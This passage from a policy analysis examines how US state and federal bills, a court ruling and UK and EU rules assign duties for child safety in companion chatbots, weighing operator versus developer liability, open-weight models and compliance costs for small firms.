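The GUARD Act, sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley, would apply operator-only duties nationwide. Hawley's office reported in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 11 May, and Hawley has since pressed the majority leader for a vote.

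Hawley's substitute text, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), covers anyone who makes a chatbot publicly available "to end consumers", regardless of size or revenue. It has no developer shield, but the words "end consumers" seem to provide some of the same protection by excluding companies that only sell model access to businesses.

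Anyone who offers an AI companion would have to require every user to open an account. On the day the act took effect, 180 days after enactment, the operator would have to freeze existing accounts until their holders proved they were adults. It would also have to check the ages of new users, recheck all users periodically and shut out minors. A typed birth date would not be enough proof of age. Each violation could cost up to $250,000. State attorneys general could seek court orders but not fines. State laws at least as protective would stay in force.

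The bill also creates two criminal offences, which omit the words "end consumers". One covers making a chatbot publicly available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. The other applies the same test to chatbots that push minors towards suicide, self-harm or violence. Each carries a fine of up to $250,000 per offence. These provisions could reach further up the supply chain than the civil duties. Someone who packages a sexual character with the software to run it, and posts the package on a hub for other developers, may not serve consumers but has arguably made a chatbot publicly available.

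The publisher of a general base model would face much less risk. The bill defines a chatbot as an interactive computer service or a software application, which a weights file on its own probably isn't. To be liable, the publisher would also have to know, or recklessly ignore, what that particular chatbot does with minors. This knowledge test protects a developer who is unaware of the harm, much as a liability shield would, but not one who knows about it. It therefore fits the argument from control better than Idaho's unconditional clause does.

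The civil duties fit badly when there is no central service. Suppose someone gives away a program that runs Leo on a home computer. The program is a software application, and Leo is a persistent character built to keep a relationship going, so the author has offered consumers an AI companion, even though the author earns nothing and runs no server.

| Duty in the GUARD Act | What the author of a free local program could do |
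|---|---|
| Tell users in each conversation that Leo is an AI | Build the notice into the program |
| Require an account | Create a profile stored on the user's own computer |
| Verify that the user is an adult | Connect to an outside checking service, or read an age from the operating system if the system holds one based on identity documents |
| Freeze existing accounts | Nothing for copies that people have already installed |
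| Check ages again periodically | Make the program repeat the check, which users could avoid by keeping an old copy |
| Shut out minors | Block them in the program, though a skilled user could remove the block |

The bill also bars an operator from treating a user as an adult merely because a verified adult uses the same device, so a parent's age check on a shared family computer would not cover a teenager. Program authors would probably respond by removing the characters and distributing an empty program into which users load their own model and character. The teenager would then assemble Leo at home and make it available to nobody else. The program's author might still owe the basic notices, but no one would clearly owe the age check.

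Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes four bills on addictive design and chatbots that another Senate committee advanced, setting up a conflict with a package the House had already passed. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI firms and would override state AI laws. If that duty applied to developers, it would depart from the operator-only approach.

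### Who supports this drafting, and who objects

Google supported Nebraska's original bill at the February hearing, as did Tech Nebraska and the Greater Omaha Chamber. The committee's record lists no opponents. Transformer found that Google had also backed the bills in Hawaii and Arizona, and that a Google representative had suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. Five of the six bills Transformer compared became law, including Nebraska's, which was revived in LB 525. Arizona's was vetoed. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that the tech industry had heavy input into many state bills and that some of the enacted laws exempt a majority of the most popular chatbots.

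The texts support the idea of a common source. As introduced, the Nebraska and Idaho bills defined an operator in nearly identical words and shared most of the shield. Their duties also resemble Google's proposals for federal law in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, which calls for notices that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on gamified rewards and a protocol for questions about self-harm. This does not prove that Google wrote the shield. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he had not seen a model bill, though Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Google did not answer Transformer's questions.

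An operator-only rule would protect Google when it sells access to its models or publishes open-weight ones, but not when it offers the Gemini chatbot, because Google itself operates it. Google benefits more from the exemptions for voice assistants and for chat features inside other software.

The critics Transformer quotes mostly object to those exemptions and to weak enforcement. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance feared that the bills would be "cementing the status quo". Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition warned that attorneys general may lack the staff and money to enforce the laws alone. The Nebraska committee had made enforcement by the Attorney General optional instead of mandatory. These objections concern what operators owe and who can make them comply, so a critic could hold all of them and still agree that the operator is the right party to hold responsible.

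Advocates' model bills partly support this position. The *SAFE AI for Kids Act* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, defines an operator as whoever deploys, makes available or operates a chatbot, including a developer that deploys its own system. The model law from Public Citizen, a consumer group, is broader and includes a developer that "operates or distributes" a chatbot. The word "distributes" might cover someone who publishes a ready-made character. The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, from the privacy group EPIC, treats chatbots as products and would hold the companies that create and release them responsible for harm.

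Operator duties also have support well beyond the industry. In *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, Hawley told Fox News that the committee's 22–0 vote had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". The digital-rights group EFF opposes the bill for different reasons. It objects to age checks tied to a user's real identity, and it expects that fines of $250,000 would lead some small developers to block young users or abandon their products.

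### Where the argument from control falls short

Small operators may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. Even if every one of Leo's users paid, the firm's yearly revenue would be less than Nebraska's maximum penalty and probably far less than a court would award for a child's death. Nebraska's Attorney General can seek actual damages on behalf of injured people, but the civil penalties go to the state, and a firm with little money might not be able to cover both. Its owners could also close it and start again under another name.

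Defenders of the operator-only rule can reply that the aim is to prevent harm, and that a court order to change or close a chatbot works against a poor operator as well as a rich one. They can add that a developer's wealth does not make it responsible for something it could not prevent. Both points are sound, but neither helps a family whose child has already been hurt. To compensate families while keeping the rule, a legislature could require operators to carry insurance, though that would raise the cost of running a small chatbot.

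The other main objection is that a developer can profit from companion chatbots without owing any duties. Free weights can bring in money indirectly, as when firms rent Alibaba's servers to run altered versions of Qwen. The reply is that this income comes from hosting, and a legislature can reach it by regulating hosts. That reply works for a developer that only publishes weights, but not for one that sells access to a closed model, because that company earns money from every message and can cut the customer off.

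Idaho's shield covers the developer of any AI model when a third-party operator offers the chatbot, even if the developer can still intervene. OpenAI, for example, was able to suspend the maker of the Kumma teddy bear, so the argument from control does not excuse it in a case like that. At most, the argument justifies a shield for developers that have published their weights and kept no means of intervening. Neither Nebraska nor Idaho limited its shield this way.

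Even for open weights, the argument describes the developer's position only after release. Before release, the developer controlled the training data, the safety training and the decision to publish, and it chose to give up that control knowing that strangers would alter the model. Defenders can answer that a developer cannot foresee every use, and that a small firm may remove whatever protection the developer built in. The strength of that answer depends on how much protection survives fine-tuning, and on whether a developer could have foreseen a product like Leo when it published the weights.

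## The case for holding model developers responsible too

A developer that publishes a conversational model today can expect someone to use it to build a companion chatbot. Roleplay made up about half of the open-model traffic that Aubakirova and colleagues measured on OpenRouter, and Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death has been public since October 2024. Even though the developer cannot foresee Leo itself, it can expect small firms to build chatbots like Leo and teenagers to use them.

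The argument for sharing responsibility leaves the operator's duties in place and is based on the decisions developers make before release. The developer chooses how much sexual roleplay to include in the training data and whether to train the model to refuse. It can run thousands of test conversations in which a simulated thirteen-year-old talks about self-harm, and hold the model back if the results are bad. According to the complaint, as summarised by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), two Google engineers wanted to release the chatbot model LaMDA to the public, but the company refused in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies.

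Testing a base model once is also cheaper than having every operator repeat the work. Alibaba counts more than 300,000 altered versions of its models. A flaw in the original will turn up in many of them, and most small operators lack the staff to find it.

A firm as small as Leo's may be unable to compensate a family, and the developer is often the only company in the chain that could. Liability would also give the developer a reason to spend on safety, a reason the market does not provide when the weights are free.

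But some developers also have little money. EleutherAI, whose model Chai fine-tuned, is a research group, and many people who publish altered models are hobbyists. A rule written with Alibaba or Meta in mind would cover them too unless it had a threshold.

As Nhando points out, neither of Congress's main chatbot bills, the GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act, requires anyone to test a product for child safety before offering it. Supporters of developer liability have looked to other kinds of law.

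### The AI LEAD Act

Product liability law lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product, even if they never bought anything from that maker. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would apply this law to AI systems nationwide. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and it was still in the Judiciary Committee in mid-2026, according to the *AI LEAD Act* page on the tracker PolicySoup. The sponsors stress in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager* that the bill prescribes no particular safety steps. Durbin argues that the threat of lawsuits will make companies design for safety, as quoted in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* from Senator Hawley's office.

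The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, and a deployer as anyone who uses or operates one. It has no exemption for small developers or free releases. An injured person could win against a developer in four ways:

- The developer was careless in its design, which includes the choice of training data, testing and fine-tuning.
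- The developer was careless about instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it. This is strict liability, so the developer loses even if it took every possible care.

To win a claim over a defective design, the injured person must normally prove that a reasonable alternative existed at release. For an open-weight model, that might be the same model with sexual roleplay filtered out of its training data. To win a claim over a missing warning, they must prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. The bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to a person under 18.

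Failure-to-warn claims may suit open weights better than the other claims. A developer can publish its test results and known weaknesses next to the download, and later fine-tuning does not affect that document, even if it changes the model's refusals.

A deployer is held responsible as a developer only if it intentionally misuses the system or makes a "substantial modification", meaning a deliberate change to the system's purpose, function or design that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Turning a general model into a space-pilot character may well alter its purpose. But a developer that publishes weights for others to fine-tune has anticipated fine-tuning, and probably characters as well. A licence that bans companion apps for children would not settle whether the developer anticipated them, because a developer can forbid a use and still expect it. It also becomes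 harder for a developer to call a misuse unexpected as that misuse becomes more common.

| What Leo's firm did | Who would probably answer for a defect in the model |
|---|---|
| Added a system prompt to a model that the developer advertises for characters | The developer |
| Fine-tuned the model into Leo, as the developer invites people to do | The developer |
| Trained away the model's refusals and sold sexual roleplay to teenagers | The firm, as if it were the developer, and perhaps the developer too if its own carelessness contributed |
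| Any of these, when the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach | The firm, to the same extent as the developer |

In the first two cases the court would have to dismiss the firm from the suit if the developer was a party and able to pay. This nearly reverses Idaho's shield, which protects the developer when an operator offers the chatbot. It goes too far in the other direction, because a firm that ran no filter and checked no ages could drop out of the federal case. State chatbot laws would still apply to that firm, since the bill leaves stronger state protections in force.

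A claimant might avoid this by arguing that Leo is a new AI system and that the firm, having designed it, is its developer. The bill does not explain how to treat one AI system built on another, so courts would have to decide.

The last row of the table matters for open weights because many popular models come from China. The bill would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States before making a system available there, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop those that did not. It is hard to see how such an order would work for weights already on public sites. If a court could not reach Alibaba, Leo's two owners could owe whatever Alibaba would have owed, and could only try to recover the money from Alibaba afterwards. According to the bill's findings, unpredictable liability hurts small businesses, yet this rule would make a small firm cover a large foreign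 company's liability.

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat floated a draft in October 2026 that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

### Google and the Character.AI case

Courts can also hold a supplier liable without a new statute. Garcia sued Google along with Character.AI, arguing that Google had supplied a component of the chatbot her son used. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the final product and that integration made the product defective.

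On 21 May 2025 the court allowed this claim to go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's model was first built at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property, and that its cloud division provided the specialised chips without which the product could not exist. Google also agreed in August 2024 to a $2.7 billion deal to license Character.AI's technology, and it rehired the company's two founders.

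One passage in the ruling favours publishers of open-weight models. The judge wrote that if Garcia meant only that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had made public, she had not alleged that Google supplied a component. The judge compared Google in that case to a drug company whose label a generic manufacturer had copied. A publisher of weights could argue that it, too, only made something public.

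The comparison is imperfect because a published research paper explains how to build a model, while a weights file is the model, and an operator that downloads the file puts it into its product. A developer that has never heard of Leo takes no part in the integration, so a claim based on taking part should fail. A claim that the component was defective from the start could still succeed.

The court also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing, a claim that requires actual knowledge and substantial help. The court relied on Google's internal research into the dangers of its own models and on cloud services tailored to one customer. It noted that the Supreme Court, by contrast, had refused to hold Twitter liable for services that were open to everyone. Someone who posts the same weights for everyone looks much more like Twitter than like Google.

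On negligence, the court held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. A publisher of open weights can control such a risk only until release.

The ruling was a milestone, but it is a weak precedent. Google told Law360 that it had not created any component of the app (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). A post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, describes the judge as baffled by the technology's novelty. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had weighed the facts. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. According to ABC17 News, the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas,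 and the terms were not immediately available. The settlements therefore do not show what share, if any, Google paid, or whether its lawyers feared the component claim.

### Chatbots that are "foreseeably capable" of harm

Some legislators have tried to make operators answer for what a chatbot could do, as well as for what they did to prevent harm. California's AB 1064, which both houses passed by large majorities in 2025, would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour. The California Assembly's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025) lists the behaviour:

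- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- sexually explicit interaction
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or wishes ahead of accuracy or safety
- putting engagement ahead of the other protections

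Supporters, led by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, argued that the harms described in the lawsuits came directly from companies' design choices. By that reasoning, a company that cannot make its chatbot safe for children should not offer it to them.

A coalition of opponents led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association replied that no general-purpose model could meet the bill's standard. They argued that ordinary advice about losing weight might encourage an eating disorder the user had not mentioned, and that a ban on putting a child's beliefs ahead of the facts would cause trouble when a seven-year-old asked about Santa Claus. The Santa example is a little unfair, since no sensible prosecutor would bring that case, but the bill also let families sue.

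Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. In his veto message, he called the behaviour abhorrent but warned that restrictions this broad might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of the products. He wanted teenagers to learn to use AI safely, and promised to work on another bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), Common Sense Media then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure, but dropped it after criticism from other advocates. Legislators built on the measure's framework instead. The result, Adam's Law, requires reasonable measures against a longer list of behaviour.

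Connecticut went ahead with a capability test in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), which became law on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) explains that the law bars companion chatbots for under-18s when a provider could reasonably foresee that the chatbot can cause any of the harms it lists. These include encouraging self-harm or disordered eating and, with narrow exceptions, offering mental health services. Tobey and colleagues found the list broader than those in other states.

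Lawyers disagree about which chatbots Connecticut's law covers. Tobey and colleagues put Connecticut among the states whose laws cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, while Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) reads the law as covering only systems that can sustain a relationship. Both readings cover Leo, but the narrower one might not cover a homework helper.

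New York's S 9051, often grouped with these laws, would instead ban giving minors particular features, such as those that simulate companionship through personification and emotional engagement, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet supporting the bill. An operator can check its product against a list of features much more easily than it can prove what a model will never do. Leo would still fail, because personification is the whole product. The Business Council, a New York employers' group, objects in its statement *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) that the ban would also cover educational and general-purpose tools. The State Assembly passed the bill on 5 June 2026, according to LegiList's *S 9051* page, but the only New York law among the twelve that Tobey and colleagues counted on 1 September was the state's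 earlier act.

### How Leo could pass a capability test

If "capable" means that harmful output is possible at all, Leo cannot pass. A general language model has been trained on text about eating disorders, and some sequence of messages will probably lead it to produce something dangerous. The same is true of the best closed models, so this reading makes the law a ban on companions for minors.

The word "foreseeable" can be read more practically, as what a careful operator would expect from the finished chatbot. The system prompt and filters would then count in the firm's favour, because both texts concern the chatbot that a child uses, and a base model is only one part of it.

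Even this is demanding. Suppose Leo's 500 minor users each have two conversations a day, or about 30,000 a month altogether. If Leo encourages self-harm or disordered eating in one conversation in 10,000, it will do so about three times a month. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, the firm would need to run about 30,000 test conversations with no failures, and the tests would have to resemble what teenagers actually write. A two-person firm could automate the test, but it would also need a reliable way to judge the results.

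One advantage of an open-weight model for the firm is that the weights change only if the firm changes them, so a test remains valid as long as Leo stays the same. A firm that rents a closed model may have to test again whenever the developer updates it.

The firm could also rely on tests by the base model's developer, so a capability test might influence developers without regulating them. But developers would have a mixed incentive to publish their results. If a developer reports that its model often encourages disordered eating, every operator that uses the model can foresee the problem, and operators might then prefer a model whose developer has published nothing. A legislature could prevent this by requiring developers to publish such tests, or by treating the use of an untested model as evidence against the operator.

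The firm would probably just exclude minors, since the test applies only to them. Some advocates would welcome that for a companion like Leo, but for a general assistant it is the outcome Newsom feared.

### Laws aimed at the tool

Lawmakers have gone furthest in regulating AI tools themselves when the tools are used to make sexual images of children. British law already punishes making or possessing such images, including computer-made ones that look like photographs. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the British government introduced in February 2025, extends the offence to making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator that someone has made or adapted to create this material, with up to five years in prison.

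The British offence depends on what the tool is for, so it covers an image model fine-tuned for abuse but not a general one that a criminal could misuse. Responsibility therefore rests with the person who made the harmful version and those who pass it on.

British law also complicates the argument that developers should test before release, because a developer testing whether its model can produce these images might commit a crime if it does. In November 2025 the government proposed to let authorised organisations run such tests.

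The European Union has moved closer to imposing a duty on developers in general. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add a ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The ban covers systems whose purpose is to create child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. It also covers placing a system on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such output, so a developer can break the rule without intending harm. The deal gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply.

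Both approaches could apply to chatbots. A purpose test would cover a hobbyist who trains a version of Leo to flirt with teenagers, but not the base model's developer. Idaho's shield probably protects that hobbyist. A reasonable-measures test would also cover the base developer, and courts would have to decide which measures are reasonable when a later user can undo them. Text is also a harder case than images. An image of child abuse is illegal in almost any setting, but a conversation about suicide may harm one child and help another, so a general model cannot just avoid the subject.

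### The objection from lack of control

*Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, an article by the US open-internet advocacy group Public Knowledge, argues against holding developers of open models liable. Open-source developers release their work publicly and have little say over who adapts it. OpenAI, then worth $500 billion, could treat an occasional lawsuit as a nuisance, but a small team has neither the insurance nor the money to survive one. The group expects that if the AI LEAD Act passed, only developers who could afford liability would continue, and others would stop releasing open models. Public Knowledge would instead hold deployers accountable, especially those that altered a model in harmful ways.

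The article overstates the bill in two ways. It says developers must prove that they used a reasonable alternative design or that none existed, but the bill puts that burden on the injured person. It also warns of strict liability for unforeseeable uses, but the bill limits such claims to reasonably foreseeable use or misuse and excuses the developer from them if a substantial modification was the sole cause of the harm.

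Its point about small teams is much stronger. Even a successful defense is expensive when a case takes years, and a volunteer who published a model for free could face the same suit as Meta. A size threshold would solve most of this problem, as would an exemption like the one in the EU's revised product liability directive, which covers software but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Either exemption would leave some families without a solvent defendant when the operator is also poor.

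Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, adds that restricting open models may move activity to places with less oversight, such as foreign providers and private machines. The evidence comes mostly from export controls on chips, so it supports this general pattern more than any prediction about child safety. If a developer stopped publishing in the United States, Leo's firm could still choose a model from a country whose developers ignore American courts.

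Gomes also describes a gap in the rules for people who modify models. Under the European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models, they take on a developer's obligations only if the modification is significant, and the changes that remove safeguards can be too small to count. A law that holds only modifiers responsible could therefore fail to cover the person who removed the safeguards.

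These arguments are strongest against strict liability, which would make a developer pay even when it had done everything it could. They are much weaker against a duty of reasonable care before release, because that duty covers only what the developer controlled: its data, tests, warnings and decision to publish. How much such care would achieve after strangers have altered the weights is a technical question.

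### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

In the United States, developers can also argue, based on cases about computer code, that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which concerned export rules on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers likewise study, compare and build on published weights. A law that made publication ruinously risky would keep people who had harmed nobody from publishing.

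The first reply is that protection for code is limited. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Such rules need only serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Protecting children is clearly an important interest, so the dispute would be about how much speech a particular duty restricted.

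Weights may also be less expressive than source code. Programmers write code line by line and can read each other's work, whereas a training process sets billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. Developers can answer that people chose the data and shaped the model's character, much as an editor shapes an anthology.

The Garcia ruling does not settle whether publishing model weights is speech. The judge declined, at that early stage, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech, and doubted that words produced by a language model reflect a human's expressive choice. That reasoning concerns what a chatbot tells its users, whereas a person who publishes a weights file has plainly made a choice.

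The form of the law would also matter. Liability for careless design or a missing warning applies after someone has been hurt, much like the rules for other products. Requiring permission before publishing is a prior restraint, which American courts view with great suspicion. The Senate draft that Stan describes would give the government power to block unsafe models. If that power extended to open weights, it would face a much harder constitutional test than a lawsuit by an injured family.

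## The case for lighter duties on small deployers, and the case against

Under the state laws, a two-person firm owes children nearly the same duties as a company with millions of users. Startup groups object that much of the compliance work costs a small firm almost as much as it costs a large one, even though the small firm has far fewer customers to pay for it. Child-safety groups answer that a child needs the same protection whoever runs the chatbot.

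### How compliance costs fall on a small firm

Adam's Law imposes several fixed costs on operators that admit children. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, the risk assessment must summarise the operator's tests for each kind of harm, explain its methods, cite the benchmarks and research it consulted, and justify any decision to rely on public benchmarks alone. This takes about as much work for 8,000 users as for 8 million. Because the duty also covers substantial updates, Leo's owners would probably need a new assessment each time they switched to a better base model.

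An independent audit is also mostly a fixed cost. The auditor must review the operator's policies, tests and internal controls, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. A large company's audit will take longer, but not in proportion to its size. Legal advice is mostly a fixed cost too, since a firm with nine minors among its Colorado users still has to understand the state's act. The number of laws may also grow. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank ITIF, counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns of a patchwork that would complicate compliance.

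Age checks are different because a firm that pays an outside service per check pays more as it grows. California's age signal should keep this cost low for apps. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), even a business coalition that opposed parts of AB 2023, the twin of Adam's Law, welcomed the signal because companies would not have to build a second system.

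If the fixed compliance work costs $100,000 a year, Leo's firm would pay $12.50 for each of its 8,000 users, while a company with 8 million users would pay about one cent for each. Even if all of Leo's users paid $5 a month, compliance would take about a fifth of the firm's revenue.

The $100,000 figure is only an assumption. The closest official estimate is for California's 2025 privacy rules, which require risk assessments and cybersecurity audits but are not about chatbots. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that a small business would spend between $6,058 and $38,225 initially and $16,377 a year after that. A typical business would spend up to $65,312 initially and $20,431 a year after that.

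| Cost per user | Leo's firm, 8,000 users | Large company, 8 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed cost of $100,000 a year | $12.50 | 1.25 cents |
| Official estimate, yearly cost | $2.05 | 0.26 cents |
| Official estimate, highest initial cost | $4.78 | 0.8 cents |

The table uses the small-business figures for Leo's firm and the typical-business figures for the large company, which would probably spend more. The official figures support the startups' basic point, since a small business would pay about 80% as much each year as a typical one. They also suggest $100,000 is too high. At $16,377 a year, compliance would take about 3% of Leo's revenue if every user paid. But many apps are free for most of their users. If only 400 of Leo's users paid, the firm would take in $24,000 a year and spend about two-thirds of it on compliance.

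The estimate may be too low for a companion chatbot, because the privacy rules don't require anyone to test how a model talks to a suicidal teenager. Business groups also dispute the agency's figures. CalChamber Alert's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) reported an analysis of an earlier draft that found losses in jobs and revenue at least double the agency's estimate. *AI policy impacts startup competitiveness*, from the startup lobbying group Engine, cites estimates of initial costs in the tens of thousands of dollars for the notices, reports and impact assessments in other AI laws, roughly the upper part of the agency's range. A first-year bill in the tens of thousands of dollars is a reasonable guess for Leo's firm.

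Large companies may also have already done much of the work needed to comply, which a new firm would still have to do. Hughes and Austin of the Congressional Budget Office judged that a 2025 Senate bill on children's social media accounts would add little cost, because platforms already complied voluntarily or could easily do so.

### Objections from startups and civil-liberties groups

The American Innovators Network, which represents startups and developers, opposed SB 1119, the bill that became Adam's Law, unless it was amended. According to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 1 July hearing, the network argued that yearly risk assessments and independent audits would be disproportionately expensive for startups. It also argued that the limits on using children's data were too onerous, and that the ban on "excessively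 sycophantic" replies, meaning flattery designed to keep users engaged, was too vague to comply with and might violate the First Amendment.

The legislature then changed several of these provisions, according to the bill's history on CalMatters (2026). It replaced the yearly risk assessment with one before each new or substantially modified chatbot. It reduced audits from every year to every two years and gave companies below $500 million in revenue a later start. The sycophancy rule became a rule against praise or flattery out of proportion to the context, so Leo's owners must still judge how much a wisecracking pilot may compliment a lonely teenager.

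TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, objected that operators would have to reconcile two crisis protocols, one under SB 243 and one under the new law. That objection also remains partly unanswered, because SB 243's protocol stays in force and an operator that admits children must satisfy both texts. A large company can give that job to its legal department, while Leo's owners would have to do it themselves or pay a lawyer.

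EFF expects the federal GUARD Act to make the largest companies even more dominant, because smaller developers would be unable to absorb the compliance costs and legal risk. Part of the risk comes from unclear definitions, since a homework helper that tells a student "good question" might count as an AI companion. EFF also warns that databases of identity documents attract thieves. This is a particular worry for small operators, since a two-person firm is unlikely to protect thousands of driving licences well.

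Neither group mainly seeks an exemption for small firms. EFF wants better safeguards and enforcement against bad actors in place of the GUARD Act. The American Innovators Network told the committee it would support safeguards against suicidal ideation, a ban on chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, and parental supervision tools, all of which would apply to startups too.

A separate argument for lighter duties is that the same money protects more children at a large company. If Leo's firm spends $16,377 a year and has 500 minors using its service, it pays about $33 for each. A company with 500,000 minors that spends $20,431 pays about four cents for each. A state with few investigators would also protect more children by watching the large company.

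### The case for equal duties

Mothers Against Media Addiction, a parents' group that supported AB 2023, compared chatbots with cribs and car seats, which manufacturers must build to safety standards. Few people would accept a weaker crib because a two-person workshop made it. Parents usually cannot tell from an app how many people work on it. A teenager who tells Leo about wanting to die is in as much danger as one who tells ChatGPT. Supporters of equal duties can also accept the $33-a-child figure and argue that it is a modest price for keeping a child safe. A firm that cannot afford it could exclude children, which removes most of the duties under Adam's Law.

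Small operators may also reach many children between them. *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, a California Senate analysis of the bill's cost, found no objective count of operators in the state but cited an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide. If 100 apps each had 400,000 monthly users, a threshold of 500,000 would exempt all of them, even though they had up to 40 million users in total. Open-weight models also let almost anyone launch another app.

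A threshold can also lead firms to stay below it. An operator with 490,000 users might stop growing, or move half its characters to a second company. The cost of compliance is a weak reason to do this, because $100,000 spread over 500,000 users is only 20 cents each, but avoiding liability is a stronger one. The Virginia bill that uses this threshold sets penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

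Lawmakers can make it harder for a company to stay below a user threshold by splitting up. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 796* (2026) adds up the users of every chatbot offered by an operator and its affiliates, meaning any entities under common control through ownership, contract or other means. This would stop Leo's owners from getting below the threshold by moving half their users to a sister company. But if someone published Leo's weights and 50 unrelated people each put the character online, their users would not be added together, and each person could stay below the threshold.

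Exempt apps might also attract the children whom larger services turn away, and many of those services will probably exclude minors to save money. A fourteen-year-old who fails an age check will look for a chatbot without one, and an exemption would make such chatbots legal and easy to find. Supporters of lighter duties can answer that foreign sites and models on home computers are already available without age checks, and that strict rules would drive users of small American services to them. The exemption would do more harm if most teenagers get their chatbots only from app stores, where the exempt apps would be.

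The two sides disagree more about how firms should prove compliance than about how chatbots should behave. The American Innovators Network accepts suicide safeguards, and its strongest complaints about cost concern assessments and audits. American product law similarly requires very small makers of some children's goods to meet safety standards but exempts them from some outside laboratory testing, though not for cribs. Under such a rule for chatbots, Leo would have to refer suicidal users to a crisis line from its first day, but only larger operators would have to pay an auditor. The objection is that reporters, researchers and investigators are least likely to examine small operators, so without an audit nobody may check whether the crisis referral works.

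### Size thresholds in bills and in law

All twelve state laws hold whoever offers the chatbot responsible, as Eichen and Leong explain, so none appears to exempt small operators from its main duties. Adam's Law only delays audits for smaller companies, and under Colorado's draft rules an operator's size would matter only in judging its age checks.

| Design | Example | Status | Effect on Leo's firm |
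|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | Virginia SB 796: main duties start at 500,000 worldwide | Passed the Senate, held over to 2027 | AI notices only |
| Registered users | A Kentucky bill: more than 10 million worldwide | Not among the enacted laws | Exempt |
| Staff | New York A222A: more than 20 employees | Failed in 2026 | Exempt |
| Revenue | Adam's Law: audits can wait below $500 million | Law | No audit before 2032 |
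| Risk of the product | Tiers proposed for AB 2023 | Not adopted in Adam's Law | Probably in a high tier |
| Phased dates | Adam's Law: stages from 2027 to 2032 | Law | More time to prepare |
| Two-year audit cycle | Adam's Law | Law | Half as many audits as under a yearly rule |
| Right to correct a violation | Absent from Adam's Law and SB 796 | Not adopted in Adam's Law | Possible penalty for a first mistake |

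The status of the Virginia and New York bills comes from Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker last updated in June 2026.

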